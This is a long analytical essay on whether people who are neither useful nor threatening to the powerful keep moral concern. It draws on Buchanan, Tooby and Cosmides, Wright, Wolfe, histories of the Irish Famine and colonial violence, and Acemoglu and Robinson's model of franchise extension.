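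*The Morality of Inclusion*, which Buchanan wrote as the Soviet bloc was breaking up into new states and market economies, asks what general obligations people have to let others into their states and economies when those others would benefit. One case he has in mind is a rich region that secedes from a poor one simply to become richer. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes held that people should make peace with others who are willing to do the same. Buchanan argues that this rule requires people to include only those whose cooperation they need for safety and a comfortable life.

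He allows for a more limited duty even if there is no general duty of inclusion. People who have cooperated for a long time may reasonably expect to continue, so neither side should stop suddenly without compensation or some arrangement to ease the transition. A mining company that has employed a town for a century would owe the town something when the pit closed. Such a duty helps people who were once needed, but does little for those who grow up after the closure.

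Buchanan and three colleagues returned to the problem in *From Chance to Choice* (2000), a book on genetics and justice. They identified two legitimate interests that conflict. People with fewer abilities have an interest in being able to take part fully in their society's main system of cooperation. Everyone also has an interest in access to the most productive system in which they can take part effectively. The book tentatively suggests first helping as many people as possible reach a good enough level of participation, then giving more weight to productivity.

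In *Is Moral Theory Perplexed by New Genetic Technology?*, Arneson objects that the problem is neither new nor especially mysterious. He favours giving help where it does the most good, with extra weight for people whose lives are going badly. Disabled people would often have a strong claim to help, but not an unlimited one, because at some point a small improvement for one person could require too great a sacrifice from others. He criticises a fixed threshold for the same reason, since raising a few people to it might take enormous resources.

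Arneson also doubts that societies face one large choice of system, since they make many smaller decisions about who can take part in what. For instance, a government might use taxes and regulation to encourage firms to employ people with severe intellectual disabilities, but decide against simplifying political debate until those people could follow it. This is a more realistic picture of how people become useless. The warehouse owner bought some screens, as other owners did, without choosing a society that has no room for people who cannot read.

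Arneson's approach measures how well people's lives go, so it could favour paying the packer a good income over finding him a job. That might be better for many people. But a man with a job can threaten to stop working, whereas a man who lives on a payment has no such leverage if the payers change their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* describes a view of disability as human variation that current norms and infrastructure accommodate poorly. On that view, changing the warehouse would be at least as natural a response as compensating the packer.

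### The banker's paradox

People may owe something to those who are not useful to them and still fail to provide it, and evolutionary theories give some reason to expect this. *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1996) begins with the complaint that banks lend only to people who do not need the money. A banker has limited funds and wants them repaid, but the people who most need a loan are often the least likely to repay it.

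Tooby and Cosmides think that early hunter-gatherers faced a similar problem. Somebody who had broken a leg or run out of food needed help badly, but she had become less likely to return the favour. Those who helped her gave up time and food that could have gone to somebody with better prospects. Natural selection might therefore have favoured people who deserted their companions when they were most needed.

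The paradox does not apply to every kind of need. Holding out a branch to a drowning man takes little effort and makes him fully useful again at once, so he may be a better investment than someone who is safe. Nursing him through months of illness takes a great deal of effort and may fail. People who need a great deal of help permanently have the worst prospects.

Much also depends on whether anyone else could replace the person in trouble. Suppose that nursing a sick companion costs 10 units of food and gives her a one-in-two chance of recovery, and that without nursing she will die. The expected gain to the helper is

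p(b − r) − c

where p is the chance of recovery, b is the value of what she will provide if she recovers, r is the value of what a replacement would provide, and c is the cost of nursing her. One woman is the only person who knows where to find water in a drought. Her help is worth 30 units and nobody could replace it, so nursing her brings an expected gain of 0.5 × 30 − 10 = 5. A second woman gathers food worth 50 units, but others could supply 45 of them if she died. Nursing her brings 0.5 × 5 − 10 = −7.5, an expected loss, even though she contributes more.

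Tooby and Cosmides suggest that this danger shaped human psychology. People want others to value them as individuals, cultivate skills that their companions lack, and feel jealous when a newcomer can do the same things. They also look for friends who are deeply committed to them rather than fair-weather friends, who are hard to tell from real ones until something goes wrong. These observations are plausible, but Tooby and Cosmides knew of no experiments designed to test them.

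The calculation describes what natural selection may have favoured, not what a helper is thinking. Someone who sits up all night with a sick friend is usually not estimating her future value. Tooby and Cosmides themselves point out that many people enjoy helping without expecting anything back, and resent the suggestion that their friendships are exchanges of favours. People could have evolved to care about their friends because friends were useful, and still care about a friend who is no longer useful.

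### Choosing partners

Partner-choice models give another reason to expect that unneeded people will be treated badly. They treat cooperation as a market in which people can leave one partner for another, so the terms each person gets depend on what he could get elsewhere. Two fishermen, for example, might catch 12 fish together. If each could get 4 by working with somebody else, they gain 4 extra fish by staying together and might reasonably take 6 each. If one could get 8 elsewhere and the other nothing, splitting the extra 4 equally leaves them with 10 and 2. If the first could get 12 elsewhere, he has no selfish reason to fish with the second.

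Buchanan raises a similar issue in criticizing Philip Kitcher's theory of how morality began. Kitcher supposes that every adult in an early human group could threaten to stop cooperating, so the group had to adopt rules that took everybody's wishes into account. Buchanan replies that weaker or less skilled members probably needed the group more than it needed them, especially where other groups were far away and might not take them in. The best hunters could have pressed for rules that favored them. Even if Kitcher is right about early groups, Buchanan sees no reason why self-interested people would keep the rules equal once power becomes unequal.

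Reports from hunter-gatherers show that people watch what others give. In *Adaptations for Reasoning About Social Exchange*, Cosmides and Tooby (2015) quote Nisa, a !Kung woman from southern Africa, who refuses to share with people who never share with her. She says that if such a person gave her something nice "even once in a while", she would surely give some of her food in return. But Nisa is complaining about people who have food and keep it to themselves, so we cannot conclude from her words that she would refuse someone who had nothing to give.

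Other accounts of cooperation make it easier to include people who are neither threatening nor useful. *A Natural History of Human Morality* traces morality to interdependence, arguing that great apes support the relatives and friends they depend on, and that early humans came to depend on one another far more. In PsyPost's *Beyond Transactions*, psychologists argue that many friendships work by pooling risk, with nobody keeping track of favours. This resembles insurance, but a commercial insurer would turn away someone certain to need help permanently, while friends who don't keep track may never ask whether one of them has received more than he gave.

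### Care and abandonment in small-scale societies

If people cared only about those who were useful, small societies without hospitals or pensions would regularly abandon members who cannot work. The anthropologist Lawrence Sugiyama studied illness and injury among the Shiwiar, who hunt, forage and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon. About half of the several dozen people he studied had at some time been unable to forage for a month or more. Many would probably have died if others had not fed them.

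This is good evidence that people in such societies support one another through long periods of uselessness. But most of Sugiyama's patients recovered and could hunt or garden again, so the people who fed them may have benefited later. People who will never recover are a better test of whether moral standing depends on usefulness.

Very old people come closer to being neither threatening nor useful. Anthony Glascock and Susan Feinman compared written accounts of a sample of 60 non-industrial societies. In about half of those with usable information, people sometimes hastened the deaths of the old by killing them, leaving them behind or withholding food and care. Often the same society respected old people who were still active and hastened the deaths of those who had become helpless. This pattern fits well with the claim that people treat others according to their usefulness. However, the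 accounts vary in quality, and a visitor who heard about one shocking death may have reported it as a custom.

Skeletons provide evidence that moral standing does not depend on usefulness. At Man Bac in northern Vietnam, archaeologists found the skeleton of a man who lived nearly 4,000 years ago and became paralysed in adolescence. Lorna Tilley and Marc Oxenham concluded that he survived for about another ten years, during which others must have fed, cleaned and moved him. He could hardly have repaid them with work, though they may have valued his company or advice.

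Older fossils are harder to interpret. A Neanderthal from Shanidar Cave in Iraq lived for years with a withered arm, a damaged leg and probably one blind eye. Many researchers think others must have looked after him, but wild apes and monkeys sometimes survive serious injuries without nursing. Skeletons are also a biased sample, because people whose companions left them to die were less likely to be buried where archaeologists could find them.

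The Man Bac burial refutes the claim that people never support those who cannot work, and the inclusivist anomaly that Buchanan and Powell describe refutes it for living societies. The weaker claim that people who are not useful are at greater risk of abandonment fits both the burial and Glascock and Feinman's findings.

How much this matters for rich societies depends on why people abandoned the old. A band that has to cross a desert to reach water may leave behind a woman who can no longer walk, because carrying her could kill the children. Those who leave her may love her, and might expect their own children to do the same to them one day. In the formula for nursing a companion, the sacrifice is now so large that even someone who valued her for her own sake might not make it.

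Abandonment amid plenty differs from abandonment under scarcity because the people who withhold help could easily give it. If a wealthy family lets a grandmother starve in a house full of food, we can fairly conclude that they gave her life very little weight. Glascock and Feinman found more killing and abandonment of the old in mobile societies and harsh environments, which suggests that scarcity explains a good part of it. If so, wealth should make helpless people safer, which would also follow from Buchanan and Powell's idea that inclusive morality is a luxury good.

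But small-scale societies are a poor guide to how people behave when they have plenty. Few of them had large stores of food, and their members usually knew the people who went hungry. Rich people today can be far richer than any hunter was and never meet the poor.

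## Populations that are exploited, unneeded or in the way

Hunters who left an old woman behind in the desert wanted nothing from her, but more powerful people often want something from those they harm. Some want people's work and others want the land people live on. Those who want only the land have much less reason to keep its inhabitants alive.

The sociologist Erik Olin Wright, in *Foundations of Class Analysis in the Marxist Tradition*, builds this difference into his definition of exploitation, which has three conditions:

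1. The exploiters are better off because the exploited are deprived.
2. This happens because the exploiters keep the exploited from using some productive resource, such as land or machinery.
3. Keeping them from it benefits the exploiters by letting them take the fruits of the others' work.

The third condition is not met in what Wright calls non-exploitative economic oppression. Suppose a landowner fences off a common where villagers graze their cows. If he then hires the villagers, who now have no other way to live, and keeps much of what they produce, he exploits them. If he instead fills the common with sheep and has no work for the villagers, he still gains from their loss but does not need them.

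Wright argues that exploiters are restrained by their need for the people they exploit. Workers have leverage because they always keep some control over how hard they work, so an employer has to pay for supervision or win their loyalty, for instance by offering promotion. Wright recalls a nineteenth-century American saying that the only good Indian is a dead one, and points out that nobody says this about workers, because an employer may want them obedient but needs them alive.

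Oppressors who do not need the people they oppress would lose nothing if those people disappeared. *Exploitation and Oppression in Erik Olin Wright's Social Theory* (Peschanski, 2012) quotes an earlier work in which Wright concludes that genocide is "always a potential strategy" for such oppressors.

Wright's two categories leave out people who are unneeded but not in the way. A shopkeeper who lets a poor old man freeze on a bench isn't oppressing him in Wright's sense, because the man's poverty doesn't make the shopkeeper richer.

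| | Exploited | In the way | Unneeded and not in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the powerful gain from their deprivation? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the gain come from keeping them off land or other resources? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Do the powerful take the fruits of their work? | Yes | **No** | No |
| What would the powerful lose if they disappeared? | Workers | Nothing | Nothing |

Peschanski doubts that people who are not exploited are superfluous. He draws on Karl Marx's argument that capitalism constantly produces unemployed workers, whom Marx called an industrial reserve army, and that employers benefit from them. A weaver is less likely to demand higher wages if ten others are waiting at the factory gate, and the owner can hire those ten when trade picks up. This is a good point about ordinary unemployment, but it applies to fewer people than it seems to. Ten people at the gate may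 worry the weaver as much as a thousand would, and people who could never do his job do not worry him at all.

### When attack pays

A simple model shows how these differences could affect a ruler's choice. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Imagine a ruler who cares about nothing except his own gain and is deciding whether to attack a population, either by killing its members or by driving them out. Attacking yields

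r + t − k − b

where r is the value of what the population occupies, t is the danger it poses, k is the cost of attacking it and b is the net value of its labour. Leaving it alone yields 0, so he attacks if the sum is positive.

| Population | r | t | k | b | Yield of attack | Ruler's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful workers on good land | 5 | 0 | 3 | 10 | −8 | Leave them alone |
| The same people when nobody needs their work | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | +2 | Attack |
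| Unneeded people who are costly to attack | 5 | 0 | 8 | 0 | −3 | Leave them alone |
| Unneeded people on worthless land | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −3 | Leave them alone |

The ruler in the second row attacks people who pose no danger, and the formula contains no term for hatred. So violence can happen without hatred or fear, just because people are in the way, if their work is worth little and removing them is easy. The threat account focuses on t, so it can miss attacks of this kind.

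The people in the last row are safe from attack, though they may still starve.

The cost of attacking, k, includes more than soldiers' pay. It is higher for a ruler who would feel ashamed or who fears prosecution. The model leaves out any change in the danger a population poses and any cost of supporting that population.

The value of labour depends on how easily the ruler could replace it, as in Tooby and Cosmides's account of helping a sick companion. Wright's restraint also works better on people who expect to need the same workers later. Foster, Clark and Holleman's *Marx and the Indigenous* retells Marx's account of Java under the Dutch, where gangs stole people to sell as slaves. By Marx's figures, the population of the province of Banjuwangi fell from over 80,000 in 1750 to 18,000 in 1811. The slave traders depended on human labour for their profits, but they could move on once the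 province was empty.

### Colonies that wanted land and colonies that wanted labour

Wright tests his distinction by comparing North America with South Africa. White settlers in both places took land from the people who lived there. In South Africa they depended on Africans, first as tenant farmers and farm labourers and later as miners. In North America they did not rely on Native American labour, so they could respond to resistance with genocide.

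The historian Patrick Wolfe based a theory of colonialism on a similar contrast. According to an article in *Historical Materialism*, the field that grew out of his work defines settler colonies by their drive to secure land rather than labour. Colonists who want the land for themselves try to eliminate the native society and build their own in its place. In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, Wolfe (2006) distinguishes this elimination from genocide, although it has often led to it. Colonists can also eliminate a society by moving its members away, dividing up their common land or raising their children as colonists.

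Wolfe's most interesting evidence is how Americans classified people by race. A slave owner gained a worker whenever an enslaved woman had a child, and Americans came to count people with even slight African ancestry as Black. Each additional Native American, by contrast, was another person with a claim to land, and officials often required a minimum share of Native ancestry before counting someone as Indian. Prejudice alone does not easily explain why one rule made a group larger and the other made a group smaller. But several states wrote the strictest definition of Blackness into law only in the early twentieth century, so the interests of slave owners cannot be the whole explanation.

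The bounties that New England colonists offered are more direct evidence of what they wanted. Foster and colleagues reproduce Marx's list of prices. In 1744, after declaring one tribe to be rebels, Massachusetts offered £100 for the scalp of a male aged twelve or over, £105 for a male prisoner, and £50 for a woman or child, dead or alive. Foster and colleagues infer that the aim was genocide, not slavery. The prices partly support this, since a government that wanted workers would presumably have paid much more for living captives. However, the colony was at war, so its leaders were afraid as well as greedy, and the bounties are a poor example of violence without fear.

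A larger problem with comparing the two continents is that epidemics killed a great many Native Americans, whereas Africans remained a large majority in South Africa and some belonged to powerful kingdoms. Exterminating them would have been extremely difficult even if nobody had wanted their labour. In the model, South Africa had both a high b and a high k, and either could have been enough to prevent extermination.

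A comparison within one colony partly avoids this problem. In the eighteenth century, Dutch-speaking farmers in the Cape Colony used Khoikhoi herders as shepherds and servants, often by force. They also formed armed bands to attack San hunter-gatherers, whose hunting grounds they wanted for pasture. The farmers killed many of the adults and took many of the children home to work. The contrast fits the model well, although the San also raided the farmers' livestock and so posed some danger.

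The value of people's work protects them only if it matters to whoever decides whether to attack. In 1904 the Herero rose against German rule in what is now Namibia. The governor, Theodor Leutwein, opposed exterminating them, partly because the colony needed their labour. But the farmers who would have benefited from that labour did not command the army. General Lothar von Trotha, whom Berlin had sent to command the troops, drove the Herero into the desert and threatened to shoot any who stayed in German territory. Most of the Herero died. Berlin withdrew Trotha's order within months, and the Germans put survivors into camps and made them work.

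Wolfe's critics think he separates land from labour too sharply. The historian Robin Kelley objects that settlers in southern Africa wanted both. Foster and colleagues complain that scholars of settler colonies have moved away from Marx, who treated the theft of land and the enslavement of workers as parts of the same process. Settlers in North America removed the native population and brought in enslaved Africans to work much of the land.

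Colonists there were often short of workers, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that they had no use for native labour. The British writer Edward Gibbon Wakefield even wanted colonial governments to keep land expensive so that new immigrants could not afford farms and would have to work for wages. Settlers could have tried harder to employ Native Americans, and some did enslave them. But native people knew the country and could escape to relatives nearby, while colonists could import Africans and poor Europeans who had nowhere to escape to. These alternatives made native labour worth little to the colonists, even though native people were able to work.

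The conquest of North America was an attack on Native Americans, whether settlers killed them or soldiers marched them west. Officials later neglected them on many reservations, on land that few settlers wanted. But land can become more valuable. In 1868 the United States recognized the Black Hills as part of the Sioux reservation, and in 1874 an army expedition found gold there. Congress then made further food rations conditional on the Sioux giving up the hills, and took the land in 1877. Thirty years earlier, the British government had similarly made famine relief in Ireland conditional on people giving up land.

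### The Great Irish Famine

A fungus that destroys potatoes reached Ireland in the autumn of 1845. According to Ó Gráda's *Ireland's Great Famine*, it ruined about a third of that year's crop, nearly all of the next year's and most of the 1848 crop. About three million people lived mainly on potatoes and were too poor to buy other food. A man might eat four or five kilograms of potatoes a day. About a million people died, or one in eight of the population, most from infectious diseases rather than starvation. The blight also struck elsewhere in Europe, but it didn't cause such a catastrophe anywhere else.

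Ireland was then part of the United Kingdom, and the government in London began by paying hungry people to work on roads and other projects. In the spring of 1847 these schemes employed 700,000 people. The wages were too low, the work often did not go to the neediest, and men who were already weak had to stand outside in winter. Hugh Dorian, who lived through the Famine as a boy in Donegal, remembered the wage as ninepence a day and called the scheme "next to slow murder".

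Soup kitchens then replaced the public works and fed three million people a day at their peak. The historian Peter Gray thinks they were the only relief measure that clearly reduced deaths, because they got food to the people who needed it most. The government closed them after a few months. From the autumn of 1847 it treated the famine as a local problem and left most relief to the workhouses, which could not cope. Ó Gráda estimates that about a quarter of all famine deaths occurred in the workhouses.

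The government also shifted the cost of relief to Ireland's 130 poor-law unions, districts that raised their own taxes to support their own poor, so the districts with the most hungry people had the least money to feed them. The historian James Donnelly, in *The Great Famine and its interpreters, old and new*, quotes Charles Trevelyan, the Treasury official who oversaw relief, as saying proudly, "The struggle now is to keep the poor off the rates." When the poorest unions faced bankruptcy in 1849, London made other Irish unions help fund them. The Irish nationalist John Mitchel asked why, if the kingdom was united, a district in Leinster should help Mayo when a district in Yorkshire did not have to.

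These were all failures to help. But in the same years, half a million or more people also lost their homes because others threw them out.

Under the "quarter-acre clause" of an 1847 Irish poor law, anyone who held more than a quarter of an acre had to give up the rest to qualify for relief. Families had to choose between getting food now and keeping the land they needed to grow it later. Another rule made landlords pay the whole poor tax on their smallest holdings, so a landlord with many poor tenants could cut his tax bill by removing them. In 1852 an Irish poor-law commissioner called the poor law "the great instrument which is clearing Ireland" and said it supplied both the motive and the means.

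RTÉ's article on the Famine, *That diabolical system*, uses police and court records to estimate that landlords evicted at least 100,000 families, or about half a million people. Including people landlords pressured or paid to leave, the total may have been as high as three-quarters of a million. The exact number is unknown because the police only began recording evictions systematically in 1849. University College Cork's *The Great Irish Famine* reports that close to 300,000 family holdings vanished, which suggests that death and emigration emptied a large share of them without a formal eviction.

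The landlords' behaviour fits the model quite well. When the blight first struck, they reduced rents and contributed to relief, hoping the crisis would soon pass and their tenants could pay again. As it went on, many tenants produced nothing for the landlord and added to his taxes. Once the land was empty, he could use it for larger farms or sell the estate more easily. Lord Gort's estate in Galway became more attractive to a buyer after 440 people were cleared from it. Evicting people was also easy. Landlords could hire local men to knock down the houses, and the tenants were usually too weak or discouraged to resist, though there were some reprisals, including the murder of a landlord, Denis Mahon, in Roscommon.

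In the longer run, landlords seem to have lost little from the fall in population. Ó Gráda writes that any losses were more than made up for by prompter payment of rent and higher prices for products such as livestock, which need much land and little labour. This is close to Wright's description of people whose disappearance does the powerful no harm, though the crisis itself bankrupted many landlords. Workers who survived also gained, because scarcer labour let them bargain for better pay.

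Shopkeepers, doctors, clergymen and Trinity College Dublin carried out evictions, as large landowners did. Poorer people could also find their neighbours in the way and took over their fields. Dorian hated these "grabbers" more than anyone.

### Neglect or intent

Historians still argue over whether the British government meant the Irish to die in the Great Famine. John Mitchel accused it of deliberately killing a million and a half people. He pointed out that merchants exported food while people starved, and argued that officials had designed relief to make it easier to remove the poor from their land.

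Donnelly thinks Mitchel was wrong about genocide and misunderstood the food trade, since grain exports fell during the Famine and imports eventually soared. But he agrees that keeping the 1846 harvest in Ireland might have fed people until foreign grain arrived in early 1847. He thinks Mitchel's criticism of the relief system was much stronger, because the poor law did lead to mass evictions.

The Dublin Review of Books' *A Jig in the Poorhouse* (2013) quotes Gray as calling the charge of "culpable neglect" indisputable. Gray found that several ministers consciously put moral or economic aims above human life, but found no policy of deliberate genocide. The Irish Times' *Research points finger at dogma and neglect* reports that Ó Gráda agrees about the neglect. Another historian, Ciarán Ó Murchadha, thinks whether it was genocide depends on the definition. He believes there is a case to answer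 if genocide includes deliberately using an environmental disaster to destroy a people under the pretext of reform.

The essay in the Dublin Review of Books suggests judging particular policies instead of the whole Famine. Under the 1948 United Nations convention, genocide includes deliberately imposing living conditions calculated to destroy all or part of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. A lawyer might ask whether the quarter-acre clause meets that definition even if the Famine as a whole does not. This approach is sensible, although the clause's supporters could reply that they wanted to turn smallholders into labourers and not to destroy the Irish.

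The British government neglected Ireland during the famine by refusing to provide enough relief. Ministers wrote constantly about the distress there, so the neglect did not come from inattention. It was not plain indifference either. Trevelyan described the famine as a "sharp but effectual remedy" sent by God for Ireland's social problems, and many British politicians feared that generous relief would stop the Irish from learning their lesson. The Irish Times' *The Famine as instrument of fate* quotes Gray as placing more of the blame on the British political public, which widely shared these beliefs, than on the ministers.

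The evictions were hostile exclusion, since landlords meant to drive people off the land even if they did not wish them dead. In many places neglect came first and made eviction easier, because starving people were too weak to defend their homes. The ministers shared some of the landlords' aims. They thought Ireland needed larger farms and fewer people on tiny plots, and hunger was producing both.

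The simple model assumes that a ruler gains nothing by leaving people alone, but if they are already starving, he may only have to wait to get what they have. For the unneeded people who are hard to attack (r = 5, k = 8), an attack leaves him 3 worse off, but if they all die or leave because he withholds help, he gains their land, worth 5, without attacking. Neglect may therefore be more dangerous than the model suggests for people who occupy something valuable and cannot survive without help.

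Neglect of this kind is also hard to distinguish from a siege. A minister who could send food but doesn't, and is pleased with the result, has come close to attacking the people who go hungry. Most of the British ministers probably stopped short of this, since they paid for the soup kitchens and seem to have believed that their later policies would eventually help Ireland. They also faced a very difficult problem. The Irish Catholic's *The Irish Famine* reviews a book whose author blames the government for protecting the Treasury but concludes that some death and upheaval among the Irish poor was unavoidable.

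### Surplus people in rural Asia

Many people who left Ireland found work in Britain or America. The anthropologist Tania Li argues that rural people in Asia who lose their land today often have no such prospect. Li's later work *Surplus Populations* criticizes the World Bank for assuming, in a report on agriculture, that people in every country would sooner or later move from farms to factories. Highlanders on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi who have lost their land gain nothing from new factory jobs in China.

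Li (2009), in *To Make Live or Let Die?*, describes such people as surplus to the needs of capital and argues that they are not a plausible reserve of labour. This challenges Peschanski's use of Marx. Companies and governments have taken land that people lived on, governments have cut rural support programmes, and too few factories have opened to employ everyone who has had to leave. Li asks who would act to keep these people alive, and why.

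Her title comes from the philosopher Michel Foucault, who wrote that modern governments exercise power by looking after the life and health of some populations and letting others die. People who are left to die in this sense usually die slowly. A family may eat too little for years and lose a child to an illness that a nearby clinic could have treated, without anyone attacking them or reporting a famine.

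Li compares Indonesia with India. In 1965 and 1966 the Indonesian army and its allies killed around half a million people, and perhaps many more, whom they accused of being communists. Many victims belonged to organizations that demanded land for poor farmers. The killers saw them as a threat, so the massacre fits the threat account better than a theory about useless people. Li argues that the massacre also left the rural poor badly exposed to neglect in later decades, because the organizations that might have defended them were gone.

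Campaigners in India had more freedom to act. In 2001, they went to the Supreme Court to demand a "right to food" while the government was storing huge quantities of grain and people were going hungry. The court ordered schools to provide cooked lunches, and in 2005 parliament promised every rural household up to 100 days of paid work a year. Officials have often carried out these measures badly, and many Indians have remained malnourished. But poor people and their allies could at least organize, vote and go to court, and governments had to respond.

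The south-western state of Kerala went further. It had some of the highest unemployment in India, but in the early 2000s life expectancy there was about ten years above the national average. Its voters elected a communist government in 1957, and tenants and farm workers built strong unions. Land reforms in the 1970s ended most tenancy and gave many labourers rights to the small plots their huts stood on. Ration shops sold cheap grain to almost everyone, and rival parties competed to offer voters better schools and clinics.

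Kerala is good evidence that a society can protect people whose labour it does not need, even without being rich. But those people still mattered to the powerful, since politicians needed their votes. The protection also had other causes. Local rulers and missionaries had founded schools long before the communists took office, and from the 1970s many unemployed Keralans found work in the Gulf states, where their labour was needed, and sent money home.

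Kerala's indigenous people, the Adivasis, did much worse. Settlers had taken much of their land. The state legislature passed a law in 1975 to return it, but successive governments largely failed to enforce the law. Returning the land would have angered the settlers, a large and well-organized group of voters. Adivasis made up a little over 1% of the population, so in most of the state a party could win without their votes.

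## Whether harmless people stay neglected

Kerala's tenants and farm workers won far more than its Adivasis did, partly because they could strike and march as well as vote. But the power to cause trouble can get people killed, as it did in Indonesia in 1965.

Being dangerous can make people's treatment worse or better. The threat account explains why people who seem dangerous lose others' moral concern. But rulers also sometimes give land, food or votes to people who could overthrow them. Harmless people escape the hostility but miss out on the concessions, so we cannot tell from their harmlessness alone whether they will be better or worse off.

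### Why rulers make concessions

The economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the rich men who ran nineteenth-century governments gave the vote to poorer men, who were likely to tax them, because the rich feared revolution and the poor would not have believed any other promise.

In their model, a rich elite rules a poor majority. The poor can always overthrow the elite, but a revolution destroys part of the economy, and the poor share whatever survives. In simplified notation, revolt pays when

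μY / n > y

where μ is the fraction of the economy that would survive, Y is the society's total income, n is the number of poor people and y is what each of them earns now. Suppose 10 rich people earn 21 each and 90 poor people earn 1 each, so that Y is 300. If 40% of the economy would survive, each poor person would get 0.4 × 300 / 90 = 1.33, and revolt pays. If only 20% would survive, each would get 0.67 and do better to stay quiet.

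The value of μ changes over time. In most years the poor are disorganized and would gain nothing by revolting, but a war or a slump may give them a brief opportunity. The elite could then offer to share its income. Suppose the government taxes everyone at 30%, the highest workable rate, and divides the revenue equally. This would raise a poor person's income to 1.6, more than he would get from a revolution. But once the opportunity passes, the elite has no reason to go on paying, and the poor know this. If such opportunities come one year in ten, a poor person can expect an average of only 1.06 in future, so the poor would revolt while they can if they are patient.

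Extending the vote solves the problem because the poor majority can then set the tax itself and collect 1.6 every year. Each rich person's income falls from 21 to 15.6, but a revolution would leave him with nothing.

People who are dangerous most of the time may never get the vote, because payments alone can be enough to prevent a revolution. If opportunities to revolt came eight years in ten, the poor could expect an average of 1.48 from payments, which is more than they would get from revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe, created a welfare state in the 1880s without extending the vote. They later corrected the formal proposition that separates the two cases, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on the correction.

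For a harmless population, μ is always zero. The elite in the model then never pays anything and never extends the vote.

Poor people who seem quiet may not be harmless in this sense. If the 90 poor people earned 0.1 each instead of 1, they would gain from a revolt even if only about 4% of the economy survived. The model leaves out the risk of dying in a failed revolt, but people with almost nothing will accept a low chance of success. People with no work and no income will probably stay quiet only if they believe they cannot win.

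People who win the vote while they are dangerous may become harmless later. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the elite cannot take the vote back, because doing so is usually difficult once political parties have formed. France was an exception. The revolution of February 1848 gave all men the vote and gave the unemployed of Paris paid work. In June the government moved to close the work scheme, which many taxpayers resented, and the army crushed the workers who rose in protest. Two years later, parliament took the vote away from 2.8 million men.

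### Concessions or force

Much of Acemoglu and Robinson's evidence comes from British history. They quote Earl Grey, the prime minister behind the Reform Act of 1832, as saying he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Osborne (2024) argues in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* that they misinterpret Grey and make some errors in presenting the evidence. The Reform Act of 1867, which increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million, followed riots in Hyde Park the previous summer. That timing fits the theory but doesn't rule out other causes.

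A government's fear of revolution is hard to measure, and unrest at home may have the same causes as reform. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, therefore studied revolutions in other countries, which could alarm a government and encourage its opponents even if nothing had changed at home. In 12 Western European countries between 1820 and 1938, one extra revolution abroad went with an increase of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote and 75% higher odds of a major voting reform that year. The effect was stronger when the revolution was nearby.

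This is good evidence that fear of revolution led to reform, although liberal ideas may have crossed borders along with the news. Aidt and Jensen tried to allow for this, for instance by counting the liberal writers living in each country, and the result held up.

In their theory, rulers can also use force. In the numerical example, each rich person loses 5.4 a year when the poor get the vote, so he would rather pay for soldiers if they cost him less than that each year. Rulers should therefore prefer force where soldiers are cheap or where democracy would cost them a lot. Consistent with this, Aidt and Jensen found that revolutions abroad had less effect on voting rights in more unequal countries. This is discouraging for poor people in very unequal societies, where the vote would help them most, because rulers there would also lose the most by granting it.

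Outside nineteenth-century Europe, the evidence is more mixed. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awarded Acemoglu and Robinson a share of that year's economics prize, reviews several studies. Haggard and Kaufman examined around 60 transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000 and found conflict over the distribution of wealth in just over half. Treisman found that popular protest preceded at least three-quarters of 270 episodes of democratization since 1800, but he thinks rulers deliberately chose democracy in only about a third of them and lost control through mistakes in most of the others. The Academy replies that he defines "mistake" extremely broadly. Even if Treisman is right, protest may still have mattered, since rulers under pressure have more chances to make mistakes.

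Women's suffrage is a partial exception to the theory. Acemoglu and Robinson think British women got the vote mainly because attitudes towards women had changed. Suffragettes bombed railway stations, but they posed no serious threat of revolution. So people can win rights without being able to overthrow a government. But Acemoglu and Robinson add that giving women the vote cost the elite little, because it moved little money from rich to poor. Feeding a large population that earns nothing would be much more expensive.

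Unrest may also raise welfare spending. In *Regulating the Poor* (1971), Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued that American governments expand relief when poor people cause disorder and cut it back when the disorder ends, much as the elite does in Acemoglu and Robinson's account. The political scientist Richard Fording later compared American states and found that Black unrest in the 1960s led to growth in both welfare rolls and imprisonment. If he is right, the same governments responded to unrest with both concessions and force.

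Indonesia did so on a larger scale. Acemoglu and Robinson say that the communists' strength in the countryside led the regime to spend heavily on redistribution and schools after 1965, and that inequality fell. But the regime had begun by killing the communists, so most of the people who had made the threat credible did not benefit.

In England, farm workers rioted in 1830 over low wages and the threshing machines that took their winter work. The authorities hanged 19 of them and transported nearly 500 to Australia. The riots may have helped persuade Parliament to pass the Reform Act two years later, but the Act extended the vote mainly to middle-class men, and in 1834 Parliament made poor relief harsher.

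Research on imperial Russia shows that the effects of danger can be hard to tell apart. In the 1860s the government set up local assemblies with seats for peasants. Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2016) found in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* that peasants got less representation in districts where they had rioted more often. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's claim that people who are often dangerous can get payments instead of power. But the threat account would also predict it, since officials might have shut out the peasants they feared. Later redistribution did not fit the part of Acemoglu and Robinson's model about promises.

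Concessions meant to bring peace can also be followed by more unrest. Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen (2013) found in *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?* that disturbances among former serfs rose sharply after the tsar freed them in 1861. A ruler who concludes that generosity encourages revolt may send soldiers next time.

### When resistance is futile

Rulers also defend their power with arguments. In *The Perpetual Struggle*, Buchanan thinks that contests between rulers and resisters have produced many of the moral ideas people now hold. Both sides need to organize. Rulers need allies, and they can use less force on subjects who think their rule is rightful. Resisters have to persuade people to take risks for one another, which is easier if those people all believe they are suffering an injustice.

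Each side has to answer the other's arguments. If resisters complain that a king looks after only his friends, he may claim to serve everybody, and he may have to build some roads or feed some of the poor to be believed. Ideas can also protect more people than their inventors intended. The barons who forced King John to accept Magna Carta in 1215 wanted to limit his power over themselves, but they appealed to the principle that the king was not above the law, which also protected people they cared little about.

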